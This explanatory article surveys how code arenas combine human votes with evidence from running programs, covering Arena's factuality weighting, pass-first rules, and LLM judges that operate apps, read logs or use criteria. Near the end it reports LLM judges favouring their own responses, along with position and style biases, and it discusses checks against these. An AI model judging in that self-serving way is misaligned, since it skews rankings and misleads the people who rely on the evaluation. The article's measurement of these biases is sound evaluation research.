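With code, a critic can show evidence by giving the voter an input that makes the program fail. If the critic says "enter 10 euros and three people" instead of "this page may round incorrectly", the voter can see the missing cent without having to trust the critic. A false warning in this form would also do less harm, because a voter who tried the input would see the right answer.

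## Designs that combine votes with running the code

A critic that suggests entering 10 euros for three people helps because the voter then sees the program fail. Researchers have combined human preferences with evidence from running code in several other ways. The designs differ mainly in how they treat programs that people like but that don't work.

| Design | What decides when looks and function conflict | What it can still miss |
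|---|---|---|
| Show voters the running program | The voter | Faults the voter doesn't trigger |
| Admit only programs that pass tests | The tests, then voters | Faults the tests don't cover |
| Weight votes and test results in one rating | A fixed weight | Serious faults, if the weight is low or the tests are few |
| Give an LLM judge evidence from running the program | The judge | Faults outside the evidence, and errors the judge learned from voters |

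BigCodeArena and Code Arena show voters the running program. This exposes crashes and broken buttons, but most people try the program only briefly and with ordinary inputs. The other designs add evidence that doesn't depend on how thoroughly voters test the program.

### Arena's factuality adjustment

On 14 July 2026, Arena added an optional setting to its text and search rankings that counts factual accuracy as well as votes. Checking an answer's claims is slow, so votes may not reflect whether they are true. That was the reason for the setting, and it also applies to code.

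Arena takes a random sample of comparisons and extracts the claims in each answer that someone could check on the web. Search agents then estimate the probability that each claim is true. The answer with the higher average probability wins the factual comparison, and a wider margin counts as a stronger win:

factual result for A = 1 / (1 + e^(−(p_A − p_B) / T))

Here p_A and p_B are the two averages, and T is a constant that Arena chose so that these results vary as much as human votes do. If T were 0.1, an answer averaging 95% would earn 0.82 of a win against one averaging 80%.

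If only one of the two answers makes checkable claims, Arena scores factuality as a tie when those claims are true on the whole and as a loss for that answer when they are false. If neither answer makes any, only the vote counts. A model therefore never loses factual points by declining to answer, and Arena relies on voters to penalize unhelpful refusals.

A composite Bradley–Terry model then finds one set of ratings that fits both kinds of result as well as possible. It minimises

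total loss = (1 − w) × loss on votes + w × loss on factual results + a small penalty

Each loss measures how badly the ratings predict that kind of result, and the penalty discourages extreme ratings. The weight w sets how much the ranking depends on facts rather than votes, from 0 (only votes) to 1 (only facts). The default is 0.25.

By July, Arena had checked more than two million claims from roughly 170,000 comparisons, and nearly nine in ten claims were true. Models that voters preferred tended to be more accurate, but the correlation was weak. Most of the voters' favourites lost points as w increased. OpenAI and Grok models generally held steady or rose, while Anthropic and Google models held steady or fell.

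Arena concluded that votes and factual accuracy measure largely different things. This supports the critics' view that popularity is a poor guide to accuracy, at least for chat answers. But voters' mistakes are only one possible cause of the weak correlation. Another is refusals, because a model that often refuses to answer makes few false claims but wins few votes, and voters are right to vote against it.

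The adjustment also avoids a problem with style control, which can penalise long answers that are better because they are thorough. Here Arena measures the errors that style might hide and does not adjust for style. However, the averages weight all claims equally, so a wrong dose of medicine counts the same as a wrong date of birth.

### The same formula with test results

Arena introduced the adjustment for text and search, not for code. A code arena could extend it by replacing the factual results with test results. It would run both programs on the same hidden tests and declare the one that passed more the winner, or declare a tie if they passed the same number.

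Suppose model A wins 40% of votes against model B but 70% of test comparisons, with ties counted as half a win. For two models, and ignoring the small penalty, the fitted win rate is the weighted average of the two shares:

A's combined share = (1 − w) × 0.40 + w × 0.70 = 0.40 + 0.30w

A leads only if this exceeds 0.50, so w has to be greater than one third.

| Weight on tests | A's combined share | A's lead in rating points |
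|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | −70 |
| 25% | 47.5% | −17 |
| 33.3% | 50% | 0 |
| 50% | 55% | +35 |
| 100% | 70% | +147 |

At Arena's default weight of 25%, B would still rank first, although it loses 70% of the test comparisons. Arena expects this weight to make it almost impossible for an inaccurate model to top its ranking. The effect depends on how close the votes are. If A had 45% of the votes instead of 40%, any weight above 20%, including the default, would put A ahead.

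There is no purely statistical way to choose w, the weight given to the results of running the code. Zhong and colleagues chose the weights in *SWE-IF* by how well the combined score matched voters' ratings, but here w = 0 would fit the votes best. The choice depends on what the code is for, and someone who needs a payment system would want a much higher weight than someone who needs a birthday card.

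Arena's lenient treatment of refusals would also have to change. A bill-splitting page with no field for the service charge should count as a failure, even though it never calculates the charge wrongly. The arena would also need tests for requests nobody has seen before. If it could write them only for some requests, the test half of the rating would mostly reflect performance on the kinds of software that are easy to test.

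### Letting tests decide first

A pass-first rule combines votes and test results without weighting them. If only one program passes the tests, it wins, and votes decide only when both pass or both fail.

The 70% in the example could come from requests like these:

| Test result | Share of requests | A's share of wins under the pass-first rule |
|---|---|---|
| Only A's program passes | 50% | 100% |
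| Only B's program passes | 10% | 0% |
| Both pass or both fail | 40% | 30%, decided by votes |

A's total is 0.50 + 0.40 × 0.30, or 62%, which puts it about 85 points ahead. Even if B won every vote in the last row, it would only tie A.

The rule is attractive when the tests are good, but voters cannot overrule a bad test. If a test looks for a button labelled "Split bill" and the program calls it "Divide", a working program loses. With a weighted rating, votes could offset some of these errors. Neither design catches the missing cent if all the tests use amounts that divide evenly.

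The arena must also count failures as losses. If it instead discarded every pair in which a program failed, and A again won 30% of the votes on the remaining pairs, A would trail by 147 points. That score would not reflect that A's programs pass more often.

### An LLM judge that operates the application

In *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, Chi, Hsu and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent click and type through web applications, then gave an LLM judge a recording of the interaction. Most of the team worked at Arena, which supplied the data.

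The researchers first tested whether the recordings helped a judge predict people's votes, using 6,858 pairs of websites that Code Arena users had voted on in July 2026. They removed ties and pairs in which either site failed to build, and kept only votes from people who had spent between one and ten minutes with the sites. The median time was just over three minutes, much longer than most people spent on BigCodeArena.

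This filtering makes the votes less noisy, but it removes the clearest failures and the cases where voters saw no difference. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well a judge would handle a site that doesn't start, or two equally good sites.

The researchers compared three ways of operating each site, with a budget of 30 actions:

- **Iterative:** The agent looks at the screen, takes one action and looks again before choosing the next. It can adapt to what happens, but each step requires another call to the model.
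- **One-shot:** The agent sees the opening screen and the source code, then plans the whole sequence in advance. This is cheaper, but the plan fails if the site behaves unexpectedly.
- **Heuristic:** A simple program clicks visible buttons and links at random and types stock phrases into text fields. It needs no language model.

The iterative method worked best overall. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, the results were:

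| Evidence given to the judge | Votes predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Source code | 65.6% |
| Source code and a screenshot | 67.6% |
| Source code, a screenshot and an iterative recording | 69.1% |

The full gain of 3.5 percentage points is about 240 more correct predictions out of 6,858. The screenshot alone accounted for more than half of the gain. Random guessing would be right half the time, since there were no ties.

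The accuracy of GPT-5.6 Luna, the other LLM judge, did not differ significantly whether it saw code, a screenshot or a recording. Chi and colleagues suspect that it reads code well but makes poor use of images. Running the program therefore helps only if the judge can interpret the resulting images.

A reward model based on the small open model Qwen3.5-9B and trained on 20,160 earlier votes reached 70–71% with recordings, slightly better than either LLM judge. A version trained on iterative recordings without code reached 69.0%, almost as good as one trained on the full code alone (69.7%).

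Recordings helped most with simulations and games, where a still image shows little of what matters. In a further test on 3,327 pairs of games, reward models without access to the code predicted 64.4% of votes from the first image of the recording, 67.8% from the first four and 69.3% from all 26. About 70% of the improvement thus came from adding the next three images, all from the first second of the recording. This may be because some games fail visibly in that time, or because many votes depend on first impressions.

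### Checking features that users complained about

Chi and colleagues built the second dataset to measure correctness separately from preference. They looked for complaints in 67 sessions from Arena's Agent Mode in which people had asked an agent to build a game, and turned them into requirements. For example, if a user reported that the player fell through platforms, the requirement was that the player must be able to stand on them. If the user later confirmed the repair or stopped mentioning the problem, the later version could serve as a working example. GPT-5.6 Luna drafted the labels and people checked them. The dataset has 412 labelled requirements across 222 versions of the games, with 323 requirements labelled as broken and 89 as working.

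GPT-5.6 Sol then had to decide whether each requirement worked, either by inspecting the code or by also playing the game:

| Requirements | Code only | Code and playing the game |
|---|---|---|
| Broken, correctly identified | 63.0% | 71.1% |
| Working, correctly identified | 91.0% | 92.1% |
| Average of the two rows | 77.0% | 81.6% |

The published improvement from 77.0% to 81.6% matches the simple average of the two rows, although the dataset has more than three times as many broken requirements as working ones. Counting each requirement equally would give about 69% and 76%, which is a larger improvement but a lower accuracy for both methods.

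Playing the game helped mainly with finding faults. The agent still missed 29% of the broken features, even with a list of exactly what to check. Both methods did poorly when the agent had to work out for itself what was broken.

The test also covers only faults that users had noticed. Users would easily notice a player falling through the floor, but they could overlook a missing cent and never report it. The dataset therefore can't show whether an agent would find faults that voters miss, which is the main reason a code arena would need the agent.

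### Repairing and training with the same evidence

Chi and colleagues also had GPT-5.6 Luna try to repair the broken games, with up to five attempts and a check of its own work after each one. Luna repaired 55.4% of the broken requirements when it checked only the code and 75.5% when it also played the game. GPT-5.6 Sol judged which repairs had succeeded. Sol had missed over a quarter of broken features in the earlier test, so both percentages may be too high. Luna still repaired more when it played the game, even when Sol judged the repairs from the code alone.

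The training experiment used reinforcement learning to improve Qwen3.5-9B at building websites. One copy got its rewards from a reward model that received only code, and another copy got them from a reward model that received only recordings. To save money, the experiment used random clicks to make the recordings. It left out games because random clicking is a poor way to play them.

For both copies, a site that failed to build earned a fixed reward of −4.5, and one that built but did not display earned −3.5. Only sites that passed both checks received a score from the reward model, which was trained on votes.

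| | Trained with code | Trained with recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Sites that failed to build | 18.7% | 11.5% |
| Amount of code written | Baseline | 35.7% less |

Both copies faced the same penalties for failed builds, so the difference probably came from the reward model. Reward models that read code tend to favour longer programs, which have more places to go wrong. The shorter code might also be easier to maintain, but nobody tested that.

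The copy trained with recordings also had a win rate 6.7 percentage points higher than the original, untrained model's, which the team estimates would be worth over 50 points on Arena's ranking. Chi and colleagues describe the two trained copies as similar in quality. An automated judge that Arena had calibrated to its own data picked the winners, and it compared only sites that built and displayed properly. The experiment is good evidence that recordings can reduce failed builds, but it doesn't show that the sites were more correct once they opened.

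### Judges that see logs and screenshots

A cheaper option is to run each program once and show the judge the output. Zhuo and colleagues tested this with BigCodeReward, a benchmark made from the 4,731 votes in BigCodeArena's ranking. Each judge predicted whether the voter had chosen program A, program B or neither (either "tie" or "both bad"). The judges did this with and without the results of running the code, such as error logs, plots and screenshots.

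| Judge | Without results | With results |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 58.7% | 66.2% |
| GPT-4o | 54.6% | 63.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53.9% | 62.2% |
| GLM-4.5V | 53.0% | 55.2% |
| InternVL3-78B | 57.3% | 46.8% |

Thirteen of the 15 judges improved, and the two that got worse were both InternVL3 models. Some of the largest gains were on diagrams, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from 52.3% to 71.1%, presumably because it is hard to picture a diagram from its source code.

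Zhuo and colleagues then replaced the voters with an AI judge. In their AutoCodeArena, each model answers 600 requests that represent what BigCodeArena's users asked for. The judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compares each program with one by GPT-4.1, and a Bradley–Terry model turns the results into a ranking. GPT-5 came first, ahead of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

Using an automatic judge takes far less time than collecting thousands of votes, and new models can face exactly the same requests as old ones. But the judge matched only 62.2% of human votes on BigCodeReward. It also receives only the opening screen of an interactive program, so it has less information about how the program behaves than a voter who clicks one button. A bill-splitting page, for example, looks the same when it opens whether or not its calculation loses a cent.

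### Teaching a judge what voters like

*CriterAlign* (Li, Cvejić and colleagues, 2026) improved a judge's accuracy without giving it any more evidence from running the code. On 3,785 BigCodeReward examples, the judge, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, predicted 60.4% of votes when it simply compared the two programs and 66.3% with the paper's method.

The judge first lists criteria that suit the request, then compares the two programs on each one. If the programs tie on a criterion, the judge tries to split that criterion into more specific questions. It repeats each comparison with the programs in the opposite order and discards any verdict that changes. Finally, it weighs the remaining verdicts and picks a winner or declares a tie.

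An existing method that scored each program separately against a list of criteria reached 55.0%, worse than using no list at all. Changing the method to compare programs directly raised its score to 61.8%.

Much of the remaining gain came from written guidance about voters' habits. Another language model looked for patterns in how the judge's choices differed from the voters' in the other fifth of the data, and summarised what people seemed to care about. Adding only this guidance to the simple judge raised its accuracy from 60.4% to 64.4%.

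That is a sensible way to predict votes, but it can't distinguish voters' good judgement from their bad habits. If voters often overlook faulty calculations when a page is attractive, the guidance may lead the judge to put more weight on attractiveness. The judge would then predict votes more accurately because it had learned the voters' mistake.

### Exploring an application systematically

*WebCraftBench* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) uses a technique from software testing to make an agent explore an application more thoroughly. Before the agent starts, a tool adds counters to the application's code to record which parts run. If three actions in a row reach no new code, a second language model reads the parts that haven't run and suggests what to try next. The agent can take up to 100 steps.

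With coverage guidance, the median share of functions executed rose from 91.9% to 94.3%, which helps to find forgotten menus and broken pages. But an agent could reach 100% coverage and still miss wrong results. For example, if it tests a bill splitter only with 30 euros shared among three people, it won't see the cent that goes missing when the bill is 10 euros.

LLM judges then use the records to give equally weighted scores for appearance, usability and how well the application meets the request. The last score is divided equally among functional, content and visual requirements, so functional requirements directly count for only one ninth of the total. Failures also lower the usability score, but appearance still counts for a good deal.

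Liu, Zou and colleagues compared the scores with human preferences on 197 pairs of applications from a private copy of Code Arena at Tencent, where they work. People preferred the higher-scoring application in 168 pairs (85.3%). Before this comparison, six annotators had reviewed all the votes and corrected those they considered careless, so the result doesn't show how well the scores would predict the original votes.

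The automated score agreed with human preference in 74% of pairs when the two applications' scores were nearly equal, and much more often when they were far apart. Among the 50 pairs with the largest gaps, there was only one disagreement. In that pair, one application had a polished interface but crashed when the user tried its main function, while the other looked plainer but worked. The working application had the higher automated score, but the human preference, even after review, was for the one that crashed.

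This is a single case, but a larger result from the same study supports it. Average scores for appearance and usability had a correlation of 0.85 across 17 models, but the correlation was only 0.36 for individual applications. A ranking based on looks may therefore put the models in roughly the right order, but looks are a much less reliable guide for choosing between two particular applications.

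### Why the accuracy figures are not comparable

It would be easy to line up these results and conclude that WebCraftBench has the best judge. The percentages measure different things, however:

| Study | Possible answers | Whose choice counted as correct | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, LLM judges | A or B | Original voter, after at least a minute | 69.1% |
| BigCodeReward | A, B or tie | Original voter | 66.2% |
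| *CriterAlign* | A, B or tie | Original voter | 66.3% |
| *WebDevJudge* | A, B or tie | Experts with a rubric | 70.3% |
| *WebCraftBench* | A or B | Voter, as corrected by annotators | 85.3% |

Removing ties makes a large difference on its own, as it did when experts repeated WebDev Arena's votes. The programs also came from different generations of models, and some pairs were much closer in quality than others.

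Even on identical data, a higher score would not necessarily mean a better judge of software. If voters choose the working program in 75% of pairs where exactly one program works, a judge that always copied the voters would score 100% but pick the broken program in a quarter of those pairs. A judge that always picked the working program would score only 75%.

If a judge picks the working program with probability c, and its mistakes are independent of the voters' mistakes, then

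agreement with voters = 0.75 × c + 0.25 × (1 − c)

At c = 90%, this gives 70%, close to several of the published results. So a score of 70% could come from a judge that is excellent at recognising working programs, or from one that is fairly good at guessing which page people will find attractive. To tell these judges apart, researchers need pairs with known faults as well as votes.

The same problem affects methods that use predicted preferences to fill gaps in human data, as PULSE did with star ratings. Better predictions estimate people's judgments more precisely but don't correct the errors in those judgments.

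### How LLM judges go wrong

LLM judges also make errors. In Li and colleagues' *WebDevJudge*, the best LLM judge, GPT-4.1, matched the experts' verdicts on 70.3% of 654 pairs, compared with 84.6% for human judges.

The order of the programs affected judges' verdicts. GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in about 17% of pairs when the two programs swapped places, and in those pairs it nearly always favoured whichever program came second. Those pairs were no more likely than others to be close calls. Running each comparison in both orders, as Chi and colleagues did, removes most of the effect on a ranking but doesn't help the judge identify the better program.

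Automated judges also read requirements too literally. One request implied a row for rating a "Demonstration", and the page labelled an equivalent row "Presentation". People accepted this, but the automated judges did not. A test that requires a particular button label has the same weakness, which a language model's flexibility is supposed to avoid.

The third problem was deciding whether a feature worked at all. Li and colleagues tested this with 502 specific tasks:

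| Judge | Working features it accepted | Accepted features that worked |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, reading the code | 90.0% | 72.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3, reading the code | 93.5% | 69.6% |
| UI-TARS-1.5, operating the page | 70.3% | 82.4% |

Judges that read the code were too lenient, because code for a feature can be present and still not work. The agent that operated the page sometimes failed to use a feature correctly and recorded the failure as a fault in the page, so it rejected too much. Combining the agent with a code-reading judge improved agreement with the experts by only a little over one percentage point.

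Agents have improved since then. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly recognised 92% of working features in Chi and colleagues' games, but was worse at spotting broken ones. The tasks were different, so the results aren't directly comparable, but agents now seem to be limited less by clumsy clicking than by not knowing what to look for.

Replacing voters with a language model doesn't remove the bias towards polished answers either. Soumik's *Judging the Judges* found that, on general text tasks, model judges' preference for certain styles, usually formatted text over plain prose, was far stronger than their preference for the answer shown first or second. Some judges favoured longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 favoured shorter ones.

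A more specific concern for rankings is self-preference, the tendency of a model used as a judge to favor its own responses, which Arena reported in September 2026. If people chose a model's response in 30% of comparisons, a judge based on that model that chose it 70% more often than people did would choose it in about 51%. An arena that used one competitor as its judge could therefore give that competitor a large advantage.

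Some of this apparent favouritism may be ordinary confusion. A model that can't solve a problem often can't tell which of two solutions is right, and may choose its own wrong answer by chance. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested for this by replacing the judge's own poor answer with an equally poor one from another model. If the judge chose the replacement just as often, it was not favouring itself.

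Only about half of the findings from earlier experiments, which included programming tasks with automatic tests, remained statistically significant under this check. But the bias did not disappear. On one set of general requests, Qwen2.5-32B chose its own worse answer 22.3% of the time, 11.9 percentage points more often than it chose comparable answers by other models. Most of the judges tested were small or are now old, so the size of the effect in current models is uncertain.

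One safeguard against favouritism by a judge is to repeat the judging with a model from another company. In *WebCraftBench*, Claude Opus 4.8 was the main judge and Claude Opus 5 came first. When Liu, Zou and colleagues replaced the judge with Gemini 3.7 Flash, 130 of the 136 pairs of models stayed in the same order, so one judge's favouritism probably had little effect on the overall ranking. But both judges used the same recordings, made by Claude Opus 4.8, and neither could mark down a fault that the recordings didn't show.
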